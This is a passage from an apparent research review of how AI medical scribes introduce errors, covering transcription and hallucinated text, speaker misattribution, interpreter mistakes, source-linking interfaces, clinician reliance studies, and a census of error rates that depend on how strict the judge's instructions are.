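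A note that repeats any of these errors still matches its transcript. The language model in this test was already told to support critical statements, such as allergies, with exact quotations from the transcript, but an exact quotation of a transcription error repeats the error. Jiang and colleagues then added a second model to remove unsupported content and a program to discard inexact quotations. These additions made the outputs safer in loud noise, but the number of new factual errors per extra transcription error hardly changed.

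Transcript errors can also change the recorded result of a clinical test. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* describes a patient who correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a test of concentration. The transcript contained only three of the five letters, so a note based on it could record a failed test.

### How many transcript errors reach the note

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) examined transcripts and notes separately. They played recordings of 14 simulated outpatient visits, averaging 13 minutes each, to four commercial scribes and one free one. They compared the transcripts with professional ones, counting only errors that could affect the note's content, and checked each note against a list of key facts for the case. The free scribe, E, produced edited summaries instead of transcripts,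 so the researchers could assess only its notes.

| Scribe | Transcript errors per visit | Share carried into the note | Key facts missing from the note | Key facts partly right | Key facts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 21.1% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| B | 6.3 | 15.8% | 17.9% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| C | 20.9 | 15.6% | 17.3% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| D | 22.1 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| E | Not assessed | Not assessed | 34.1% | 5.1% | 6.9% |

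The four transcribing scribes averaged 13.9 transcript errors per visit, and on average 19.5% of these affected the note. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of two to three errors per note that came from the transcript. The same calculation gives about one for scribe B and nearly six for scribe D.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that the language model partly compensates for recognition errors. Some errors probably also disappear because the note leaves out the parts of the conversation where they occur. Scribe C's transcripts had more than three times as many errors as scribe B's, yet the two scribes' notes missed or misreported a similar share of key facts. The number of transcript errors is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the note.

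Across all five scribes, 26.3% of key facts were missing or at least partly wrong, and omissions made up about three quarters of the errors. Each visit had an average of three errors that could have caused moderate or severe harm. Medication errors were the most common kind, and many appeared to start in the transcript. In one of the most serious cases, the note left out the Parkinson's drug Stalevo and replaced another, entacapone, with a seizure drug.

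The recordings were played in a quiet room with the phone about a foot from the speaker, so a noisy clinic would probably produce more transcript errors. However, the products may have improved since the tests ended in February 2025.

### Words given to the wrong speaker

A transcript can have every word right but attribute some of them to the wrong speaker. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* tested Google's NotebookLM, which got 3.3% of the words wrong and attributed 2.2% to the wrong speaker. On average, about five speaker errors per conversation changed the meaning.

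Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, explain that attributing words to the wrong speaker can turn a complaint into a clinical finding. If a patient says "it's swollen" and the transcript attributes the words to the doctor, the note may list swelling as something the doctor observed. A judge may notice a mistake when the words don't fit the labeled speaker, such as a "patient" who asks where it hurts, but either the patient or the doctor could say "it's swollen".

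The risk grows when more people are in the room. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described one draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy order, which a nurse had come in to ask about. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that relatives in India often speak on the patient's behalf, while developers train most speech recognisers on two-person conversations. The version of HealthScribe that AWS released in November 2023 could separate up to four speakers but labelled each one as either a patient or a clinician, so it had no correct label for a spouse.

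Clinical conversations are also hard to separate by speaker because people interrupt and answer quickly. *Domain-Aware Speaker Diarization On African-Accented English* (2025) found higher error rates in clinical conversations than in general speech for every system it tested. Newer methods can reduce these errors. The diarization error rate is the total time that software misses speech, treats other sound as speech or assigns speech to the wrong speaker, divided by the total speaking time. *DiaWhisper-DPO* (2026) reports a rate of 0.119 on one set of clinical interviews, compared with 0.431 for the best existing system it tested. On a noisier set, the new method's rate was 0.313.

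### Text invented in silence

Some speech recognisers write sentences when nobody is speaking. The best-known evidence concerns OpenAI's Whisper. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 13,140 short recordings in spring 2023. The recordings came from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group. About 1.4% of the transcriptions contained invented text, and 38% of those included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up health condition. Invented text was more common in recordings with longer pauses. In one example, a patient described having had a viral illness, and Whisper added that the patient took "hyperactivated antibiotics".

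Those rates are now out of date. By December 2023, Whisper produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings that had earlier triggered it. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings through five other companies' services and found no invented text. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the other services could still have failed on different ones.

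The same five researchers tested six services in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, affecting at least 0.9% of recordings. The transcripts date from October 2023. The finding mattered to clinics because, as Mei and colleagues note, the Associated Press reported in 2024 that a scribe built on Whisper had transcribed over seven million medical visits.

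More recent tests use recordings without any speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of quiet room sound (61.9%) and for 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a similar rate of 86.9% on their own clips and reduced it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found the same problem in the newer models Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, which produced text for 25% to 29% of noise recordings.

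These rates can't be compared with the earlier 1.4%, which came from recordings that contained speech. They show what a recogniser may do when nobody is speaking, which happens often in consultations, for example while the doctor types or examines the patient. A scribe that removes silent stretches before transcription should make fewer of these errors.

Training a recogniser to output nothing when there is no speech can make it miss real speech. One modified version of Whisper in Zolkepli's test produced words for only 9.3% of the clips of other sounds, but recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli got a better result by training on both silent clips and clips of a synthetic voice speaking the phrases that Whisper tends to output when nobody has said them. The best resulting model produced words for one of the 42 quiet clips and recovered 82.7% of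 spoken phrases, but it still produced words for nearly half of a separate set of real recordings without speech.

### An interpreter's mistake

When a patient and clinician need an interpreter, the interpreter can make errors before the software is involved. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five consultations in Spanish and English containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three medical students acted out the consultations, and the researchers played the recordings to two AI scribes. The table shows how many of the errors each scribe carried into its notes.

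| Interpreter errors | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| In interpreting the patient | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| In interpreting the clinician | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Omissions | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Substitutions | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Additions | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

One likely reason for the difference between speakers is that the clinicians spoke English, the language of the notes. The scribes could use the clinicians' own words, whereas the only English version of the patients' words came from the interpreter. But when the interpreter left out a child's wheezing, scribe A still recorded it, apparently from the original Spanish. A checker with an English-only transcript would flag that correct statement as unsupported.

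In another case, the clinician told the patient to take Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six, so Rabotin and colleagues counted the interpreter's error as not carried over into the notes. The notes were right about the clinician's advice but omitted that the patient had heard a different interval.

In the case that was hardest to classify, a clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient denied black stools and bright red blood, which an English-speaking reviewer would probably accept. Rabotin and colleagues counted unsupported denials like this one as carried-over errors. Without them, the overall rates would be 45% and 55%. The study used only 20 scripted errors and one pair of languages, so the exact percentages matter less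 than the finding that both scribes often repeated the interpreter's mistakes.

### What a recording of the sound cannot contain

Even a perfect transcript leaves out anything that nobody said. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters when a pharmacist asks which medicines a patient takes. Pharmacists wearing camera glasses recorded 100 simulated interviews with medicine packages in view. The researchers gave Google's Gemini model either the video with sound or the sound alone, and compared its output with a pharmacist's record.

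| Information | Correct with video | Correct with sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine name | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for taking it | 99% | 99% |
| All information | 98% | 81% |

With sound alone, the model left out 358 items, compared with 10 when it had the video. People often say why they take a medicine but not its strength, which is on the label. The test design partly explains the audio-only result, because packages were always present and the researchers had developed the instructions using video. Many of the audio-only omissions were also correct, since a scribe that hasn't heard a strength should leave it blank.

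Video introduces its own errors. The model recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg and entered "nil known" for a patient with a prawn allergy. It also saved images of the labels with a transcript, so a reviewer could check a recorded strength against the package.

### Going back to the recording

A clinician who suspects an error in the transcript needs evidence from outside it. HealthScribe scores the recogniser's confidence in each word, and a scribe could use low scores to mark doubtful drug names in the draft. But the score doesn't measure accuracy, so a clear-sounding mistake may score highly. Running the recogniser twice can also reveal errors. Koenecke and colleagues looked for text that changed between runs to find what Whisper had invented, though this method misses any invented text that stays the same.

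The timestamps on each word in HealthScribe's transcript also let software play the part of the recording that a link refers to. The clinician can then hear that the patient said "hours" and not "days", that a different person was speaking, or that nobody spoke. HealthScribe does not return the audio, so the clinic's software has to keep a copy of the recording.

Software can also write "inaudible" in the transcript and leave the point unresolved in the note. In the invented call, the doctor would then know to ask about allergies again. If the recogniser wrote nothing, the transcript would not show that the patient had spoken.

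| Error | Confidence score | Replaying the audio | Marking speech as inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | May reveal it | Reveals it if the word is clear | Helps if the software detects the unclear speech |
| Wrong speaker | Does not reveal it | Usually reveals it | Does not help |
| Text invented in silence | May reveal it | Reveals it | Helps only if someone spoke unclearly |
| Interpreter's error | Does not reveal it | Reveals it only to someone who knows both languages | Does not help |
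| Unspoken finding | Does not reveal it | Shows only that nobody said it | Does not help |

Replay is least useful for speech that the recogniser dropped, because no statement in the note links to it. To find a missing answer, the clinician would have to listen to the whole consultation or notice a question without a reply.

For interpreted visits, a scribe could transcribe both languages, and a second program could compare each original turn with the interpreter's version. In the Tylenol example, the comparison would show "six" in the clinician's English and "four" in the interpreter's Spanish. The clinician could then give the patient the right instruction before they leave, which correcting only the note would not do.

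## Showing clinicians the source: highlighting and click-through links

Replaying part of a recording is practical only if the software can take the clinician straight to the relevant few seconds. Links from the note to the transcript make this possible and also let the clinician check one statement without rereading the whole conversation.

### How two products display their links

AWS includes the links in HealthScribe's output but leaves the screen design to the companies that build on the service, so clinics may see quite different screens. Every sentence in the generated note has a field called EvidenceLinks, which contains the identifiers of the transcript segments that the sentence is supposed to summarise. Developers can use these to make the sentence clickable.

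In describing the 2023 version, AWS recommends showing clinicians the links but warns that "these are probabilistic insights generated by AI, so there could be inaccuracies". AWS still offers HealthScribe but now recommends a newer product, Amazon Connect Health, to customers who want its most advanced features. Amazon advertises that the newer product links every piece of output to its "exact source", but the technical documentation (*Ambient documentation*) calls the results probabilistic and requires a trained medical professional to review all of them.

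The newer product can also link a statement to background material that the clinic supplied before the visit, such as an allergy list. For the invented telephone call, the draft might take "No known drug allergies" from the patient's record and link to that record. The doctor could see that the entry did not come from the call, but would still have to ask the patient.

Amazon Connect Health also writes a plain-language summary for the patient, based on the note rather than the transcript. It produces both documents after the conversation ends, so a doctor who deletes "Omeprazole started" from the note also needs to check the patient's medication list for the same error.

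Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, calls its source-linking feature Linked Evidence. When the clinician highlights any text in the note, the software highlights the corresponding passage in a transcript panel. Double-clicking that passage or pressing "Play" starts the original audio. Because the clinician chooses the text, they can check a single phrase within a long sentence. They can also search the transcript for a keyword.

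The audio is useful when the transcript can't show whether a statement is supported. Fox and colleagues found a note that used a specific first name for the patient throughout, although the name was inaudible in the recording. A clinician who played the passage would hear that the name was unclear.

Links can also show the evidence for an inference. Abridge gives the example of a conversation about continuing metformin, a diabetes drug, and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. The note mentions "diabetes", though nobody said the word. Abridge considers this a reasonable inference but accepts that clinicians may disagree about such cases. A link to the discussion of metformin would let the doctor judge the inference. Statement 3, the likely gastritis, could also link to the patient's symptoms and regular ibuprofen use.

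Abridge combines its links with a system that automatically checks and corrects the summary. According to the health-industry outlet HLTH (2025), the system caught 97% of unsupported statements on the company's own benchmark of more than 10,000 consultations, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. If it performs as well in clinics, few errors will reach the clinician, and the links will be most useful for finding the ones the system missed.

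### Statements 5 and 6 on the screen

If the software must link every sentence, it has to link statement 5, "Abdomen soft and non-tender", to something, most likely the patient's description of burning in the stomach. This link would look just like the one for statement 2, "Denies vomiting", which has a genuine source. A doctor who sees the link but doesn't open it could reasonably assume that statement 5 has a genuine source too. Opening it brings up a passage about the right part of the body, so the doctor must still notice that the passage describes a symptom and not an examination.

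For statement 6, "Omeprazole started", a link that showed only the doctor's proposal would seem to confirm the statement. If the surrounding transcript were also on the screen, the doctor would see immediately below that the proposal was withdrawn, or would hear this a few seconds later if the link played audio.

A judge's verdict beside each link, "not addressed" for statement 5 and "contradicted" for statement 6, would make both problems clearer.

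### What each design exposes and hides

Developers have to make at least four choices about the display. Each option makes some errors easier to see and others harder.

| Design | Errors it exposes | Errors it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight supported sentences | Inventions with no matching passage, which stay plain | False statements that match a passage on the same topic |
| Highlight doubtful sentences | Errors that the checker flags | Errors that the checker misses |
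| Link every sentence | Contradictions, if the reader opens the link | Inventions, which appear to have a source |
| Link only above a threshold | Inventions unlike anything in the conversation | False statements that repeat the speakers' words |
| Show one passage | Errors visible in that passage, such as a wrong dose | Errors that only a later correction would reveal |
| Show several passages | Statements that a later turn corrects | Unsupported details among many relevant passages |
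| Show sources at once | Errors that the reader did not suspect | Errors on a screen too crowded to read closely |
| Show sources on request | Errors that the reader already suspects | Plausible errors that nobody thinks to check |

#### Highlighting

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a display that places a summary beside its source and colours every linked claim light blue. When the reader moves the pointer over a claim, the claim and its source passage both turn a deeper blue. An invented claim may stay uncoloured, which warns the reader that it has no source. A claim that contradicts the source may still link to a related passage, where the reader can see the disagreement.

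Highlighting only the doubtful sentences puts less colour on the page and directs attention to where the software predicts errors, but readers may assume someone has checked the rest. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a language model's uncertainty about each part of its text, raises this problem. Methods that compare a model's repeated answers report the least uncertainty when the model makes the same false claim every time. A model might well repeat a stock phrase such as "Abdomen soft and non-tender" consistently, even when it is false. *SpanUQ* recommends that interfaces tell users that low uncertainty does not guarantee accuracy, and avoid any design implying that unmarked text has passed a check.

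False alarms are the other problem with marking doubtful text. Earlier research cited in *HoT* (2025) found that good highlights saved people time and effort when classifying text, but poor ones made them less accurate. Labelling every statement with a verdict, including "not checked", could avoid some of the ambiguity about what unmarked text means.

#### Thresholds and the number of passages

Parambath and colleagues combine a threshold with a link for every sentence, so readers can open the best match even for a sentence labelled "unverified". This helps when the summary has only paraphrased its source.

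The clinicians who tried this interface said that showing one passage per sentence was intuitive and sufficient. But they were reading charts. In a conversation, a question and its answer are separate turns, so one passage may not be enough.

How the software chooses what to highlight also matters. In a study of medical questions with cited sources, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had a model highlight the sentences relevant to the question or to any of the possible answers. The model was not given the answer the software had chosen, so the highlights could not be chosen to favour it. A scribe could similarly highlight everything said about omeprazole, instead of only the turn that best matches "Omeprazole started". The clinician would then also see the withdrawal, if the software linked "let's leave that"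 to omeprazole.

#### Showing sources at once or on request

The clinicians in the study by Parambath and colleagues preferred to open sources on request. They said permanent citation markers and confidence scores would interrupt their reading. They also wanted to check only some statements, mainly those that were clinically important, unexpected or likely to affect a decision. A normal abdominal examination may not seem to meet any of these criteria, especially in a patient with a mild complaint, so statement 5 could go unchecked.

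*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four ways of presenting sources in a conversational search system: lists that open on request, cards that appear under the pointer, lists at the foot of the page, and sidebars aligned with the text. The 394 participants hovered substantially more when the design made sources more visible. Hovering is a sign of interest, but a reader can hover over a source without judging whether it supports the claim.

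#### Links from the conversation to the note

None of these choices would reveal that the invented draft omits the advice to stop ibuprofen. *Traceable Text* could help by letting readers hold down a key to highlight every source passage linked to the summary. Any passage left unhighlighted may be missing from the summary, and in the invented call this would include the advice about ibuprofen.

This would be harder to use with a real consultation, because most of the conversation doesn't belong in the note. The doctor would have to find the missing advice among greetings, repetitions and small talk. Hiding the small talk and marking unlinked turns about medicines, tests and warnings would make the list much shorter.

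### What the click-to-inspect study measured

Parambath and colleagues tested source links directly with clinicians. They recruited 46 medical students, residents and attending physicians, who each spent about 30 minutes on a video call using the interface with AI-generated summaries of invented patient charts. One chart was for an ankle injury, and the other covered several years of outpatient care. When a participant clicked a summary sentence, the software opened the original note beside it, scrolled to the matching sentence and highlighted it.

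The participants then completed the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. Their average score was 86.25, which is high. Twenty-two participants rated their likelihood of recommending the tool at 9 or 10 out of 10, and six rated it at 6 or less. Several said that the links saved them from scrolling through whole notes, and one said that seeing the exact line made the summary much easier to trust.

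Making a summary easier to trust is an improvement only if the summary is trustworthy. The study did not measure whether participants caught errors, how accurately they checked statements or how long checking took. All three researchers hold shares in Abstractive Health, which developed the interface, and two of them, Pulpo and Hartman, co-founded the company.

The participants were also reading charts about an unfamiliar patient, whereas a doctor checking a scribe's draft has just taken part in the conversation. That doctor can recognise some errors without a link, but may feel less need to open one.

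### Whether people open the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence when checking an AI system's verdicts on public claims, such as whether a windmill can generate as much energy as was used to build it. They recruited 208 people online, without selecting for medical expertise. Each participant saw eight claims, each with the system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could click to open. The system's verdict was correct for half the claims. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

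About 64% of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people had to follow links to outside pages and did so in only roughly 10% to 28% of cases, and in about 7% when the questions concerned health. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably helped, which favours a transcript panel over a link to a separate file. But these participants were also doing a paid task with only eight claims, whereas a note can easily contain 27 sentences and the doctor may have another patient waiting.

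All participants could open the evidence documents, but they still accepted 35.7% of the incorrect verdicts, along with 73.4% of the correct ones. Because no group worked without the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents improved these decisions.

The experiment gave some participants a written justification of the verdict and others an explanation of the system's uncertainty, while a third group saw only the verdict and percentage again. The explanations made no significant difference to how often people accepted wrong verdicts, but they reduced reading. In the group without a real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two. If a scribe shows a judge's reason beside each statement, doctors might likewise read the reason instead of the transcript. Showing the relevant words from the transcript first and the reason underneath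 might help, although Warren and colleagues did not test that.

People who trusted the system more used the evidence less. The correlation was fairly weak (−0.29) and doesn't establish which caused the other, but it suggests that a clinic can't rely on its most trusting staff to open the links.

### How citations affect trust and decisions

A citation can increase trust even if nobody reads it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though this may be partly because those who already doubted an answer were more likely to check. If the result holds for notes, linking every sentence would raise a clinician's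 trust in statement 5 without adding any evidence for it.

The August 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues shows how perceived support relates to doctors' decisions. In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. Then they saw the software's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, marked each passage as "Supports" or "Does not support", and kept or changed their own answer. This produced 736 pairs of decisions.

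The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the software. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 correct ones. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers unaided or with ordinary references, so part of the gain may have come from a second look at the question.

The more important results for source links come from cases where the physician and the software initially disagreed and one of them was right.

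| Initial situation | Desired response | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, software right | Adopt the software's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, software wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported the software's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no support, they did so in 2 of 25. The same willingness to follow evidence helped them when the software was right.

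The second row is based on only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The physicians also judged the citations after seeing the software's answer. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge support separately from whether they believed the answer, but physicians who already found it convincing may still have read the cited passages generously. The study therefore shows a strong association but doesn't establish how much of it the citations caused.

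Chanda and colleagues suspect that a citation that is on the right topic but doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no citation. Statement 5 has such a citation when it links to the patient's mention of burning. But the study doesn't give separate figures for citations that were merely on topic, contradicted the answer or were absent. Physicians had only two ratings, so "Does not support" covers both irrelevant and contradictory passages, and the study had no condition without citations. The researchers propose an experiment that would vary these conditions directly for both correct and incorrect answers.

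Clinicians may find a visible contradiction easier to act on than a simple link. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests automatically detecting and highlighting such inconsistencies. For statement 6, the software could show "Omeprazole started" beside the line where the doctor withdrew it, so the doctor would not have to search the transcript for the conflict.

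In both the physician study and the fact-checking study, people judged an answer to a question using evidence from written documents. Neither study tested scribe notes or used a conversation as the evidence.

### Whether links help readers catch errors

Kambhamettu and colleagues ran the closest test of error detection, using GPT-4 summaries of doctors' written notes. They chose some summaries that contained real errors, which either contradicted the note or added claims that it didn't establish. The main analysis included 20 people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council. Each answered four questions about summaries with errors, two with links and two without.

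With links, participants answered 70% of these questions correctly (28 of 40 answers), compared with 12.5% (5 of 40) without. They were also faster, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. Their confidence was about the same in both conditions, so people without links generally did not realise how badly they were doing. On summaries that experts had already checked, accuracy was 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

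This is encouraging evidence for links, but the test made errors easier to find than they would be in a clinic, because each question directed the reader to a topic on which the summary and the note disagreed. A doctor signing a draft has no such prompt and must decide which sentences to check. Clinicians would also need less help with medical language than these readers did. But a transcript is usually longer and less orderly than a written note, so links might save clinicians more searching.

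The links were fairly accurate. Doctors training in clinical informatics reviewed 159 of them and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Most of the wrong links came from errors in the summary, so the links tended to fail on the claims that most needed checking. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a reader overestimate the accuracy of a claim.

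No published trial appears to have planted errors in AI scribe notes and compared clinicians' review with and without links. Such a trial could include inventions like statement 5 and reversals like statement 6, and give some clinicians the transcript alone and others different kinds of links. It would need to measure how many errors clinicians catch, how many correct statements they delete and how long they take. Clinicians may not use the links if checking takes too long. The experts who validated the summaries and links for Kambhamettu and colleagues typically needed 10 to 25 minutes for a summary of about 150 words.

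## How often notes contain unsupported statements, and why the counts differ

The value of links and flags depends partly on how many unsupported statements the notes contain, and published figures vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, though this range is not limited to summaries of conversations. Some of the variation probably comes from how researchers count. Some divide by the number of sentences and others by the number of notes, and a reviewer with a strict definition of an error may exclude one that a more lenient reviewer would report.

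In *One note in three*, an August 2026 census of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues measured how much their result depended on the method.

### How the census counted errors

The census used 142 consultations: 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American visits from *ACI-BENCH*, and 40 consultations written by the researchers. They planted details that scribes tend to mishandle in 30 of those 40. An author who did not know about the planted details wrote the other ten.

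Scribes B and C worked from replayed audio. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote up each consultation in two formats, so it produced about half of the 565 notes.

Claude Opus 5 then searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The model rated the importance of each possible error, and only those it rated high or medium went to a panel of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Each panel member read the whole note and transcript and was told to reject the possible error if it reasonably could. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

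| Stage | Possible errors |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the twelve searches | 13,678 |
| Sent to the panel | 5,898 |
| Rejected by both models | 4,663 |
| Upheld by both models | 423 |
| Disputed, then rejected by the third model | 617 |
| Disputed, then upheld by the third model | 195 |
| Upheld in total | 618 |

Using the same model to propose errors and to judge them could have inflated the count, but Claude rejected more of the candidates (90.6%) than GPT-5.5 did (81.3%).

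The 618 findings include many duplicates, because several searches could find the same mistake. When a model grouped findings that a single correction would resolve, about 265 distinct errors remained. A cruder method, which grouped findings by similar wording, gave between 352 and 529. The share of notes with at least one upheld error is the safer figure, because duplicates do not affect it. That share was 177 of 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

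This percentage depends on the mix of notes in the census. At least one upheld error appeared in 43% of the notes from the British recordings, 28% of those from *ACI-BENCH* and 17% of those from the consultations the researchers wrote. Without that last group, the overall figure would be about 37%. Scribe A also lowers the average, because it had the lowest rate (21%, against 40% and 42% for the others) and contributed twice as many notes. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A never had to recognise speech.

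### What the clinicians' blind checks established

Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's decisions without knowing what the panel had decided. One, a physician who designed the method and co-wrote the study, accepted 20 of 21 upheld findings as genuine errors. The other, who had no further involvement in the study, accepted all 12 in a separate sample.

These results suggest that few of the 618 findings are false. But the samples also contained 13 candidates that the panel had rated important but rejected, and the clinicians accepted all of them too. In total, the clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items. Nearly everything they saw may have been a real error, in which case the panel was discarding real errors. Or clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error and asks whether it is genuine. The checks can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers did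 not plant any false errors for the clinicians to reject.

### The main kinds of error

Fox and colleagues grouped the findings by the similarity of their descriptions. Six of the 17 groups cover the main kinds of unsupported content.

| Kind of error | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen, taken for menstrual cramps, becomes nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
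| Invented identity | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | A telephone call produces a physical examination of a rash |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An electrocardiogram still to be booked becomes one performed that day |
| Options recorded as prescriptions | 14 | 4 | A choice between two antibiotics becomes two prescriptions |
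| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | A splint that the clinician ruled out becomes a splint applied |

The first group mixes inventions, distortions and omissions. In one consultation, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the maximum dose. In another, the note omitted the patient's answer to the allergy question, even though the clinician was prescribing a drug.

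The researchers did not count how often a scribe correctly left a gap in the recording unfilled, so the findings about invented names and allergies don't show how often scribes fill such gaps.

The number of consultations is often a better guide than the number of findings, because several findings can describe the same error. The 42 findings about remote examinations describe roughly 13 distinct errors, and the 11 about the splint describe roughly two, both from the same conversation.

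#### Omissions in the headline figure

The 31.3% includes omissions as well as unsupported statements, so it is not the share of notes with an unsupported statement. The largest group made up mainly of omissions has 53 findings, all from Scribe A. In one consultation from this group, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note recorded the resulting advice without a diagnosis.

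| Class | Findings | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | 207 | 33.5% |
| Added information | 181 | 29.3% |
| Omission | 143 | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 46 | 7.4% |
| Not classified | 41 | 6.6% |

Wrong and added information are the errors closest to unsupported statements, and together they make up 63% of the findings. The share of notes with these errors is harder to determine. Omissions occur in 87 notes (15.4%), and the other 90 flagged notes had only other kinds of error. Some of the 87 had other errors too, so the share of notes with at least one error other than an omission is between 16% and 31%.

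#### Identities and dates

The scribes in the census had no access to patient records, which would usually supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding the 93 findings about invented identities lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 27.3%. Also excluding the 44 findings about invented dates lowers it to 24.8%. In one of those 44, a patient said the pain "started yesterday" and the note gave the date as August 9, 2026, apparently the day before the researchers played the recording.

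These two groups make up 22% of the findings, but removing them leaves only 37 of the 177 flagged notes with no findings, because the other 140 contain findings of other kinds. The 24.8% is still not an estimate for a scribe connected to the patient's record, because the record could also prevent other errors, such as a wrong medication list, and could introduce new ones if it was out of date.

### What happened when only the instruction changed

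Fox and colleagues then took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors that the panel had already judged, and had Claude Opus 5 judge those candidates again. They changed only the review instruction and kept the model, note, transcript and settings the same.

Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate error if the statement was at all defensible or if the model was uncertain. Acceptable defences included paraphrase, normal documentation habits, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. The lenient instruction included the question "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?" Under it, the model had to uphold even a minor or arguable error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected.

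| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error | Upheld errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.00 |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.90 |

With the lenient instruction, Claude's verdict changed from rejected to upheld on 902 candidates and never from upheld to rejected. A hospital using the same model on the same material could therefore find that about 28% of these notes contain an error, or that about 97% do, depending on the instruction.

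The count also depends on the model. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone flagged about twice as many notes as Claude alone. The full panel included a second company's model but flagged the same share as Claude alone, not a share midway between the two. One reason is that the deciding model agreed with Claude in 531 of the 812 disputes across the whole census.

Neither instruction gives the true rate, because there is no independent answer to test them against. The blind checks showed that the strict instruction rejects some errors clinicians would want corrected. The lenient one counts so many things as errors that almost every note fails, so it would not help a clinic decide which notes need attention. The size of the change is also specific to this pool of candidates, and the lenient result comes from only one model.

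The Augnito comparison of a strict and a lenient judge found a similar effect. Fox and colleagues also cite a second 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, who all work for the scribe company they evaluated. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of that company's notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

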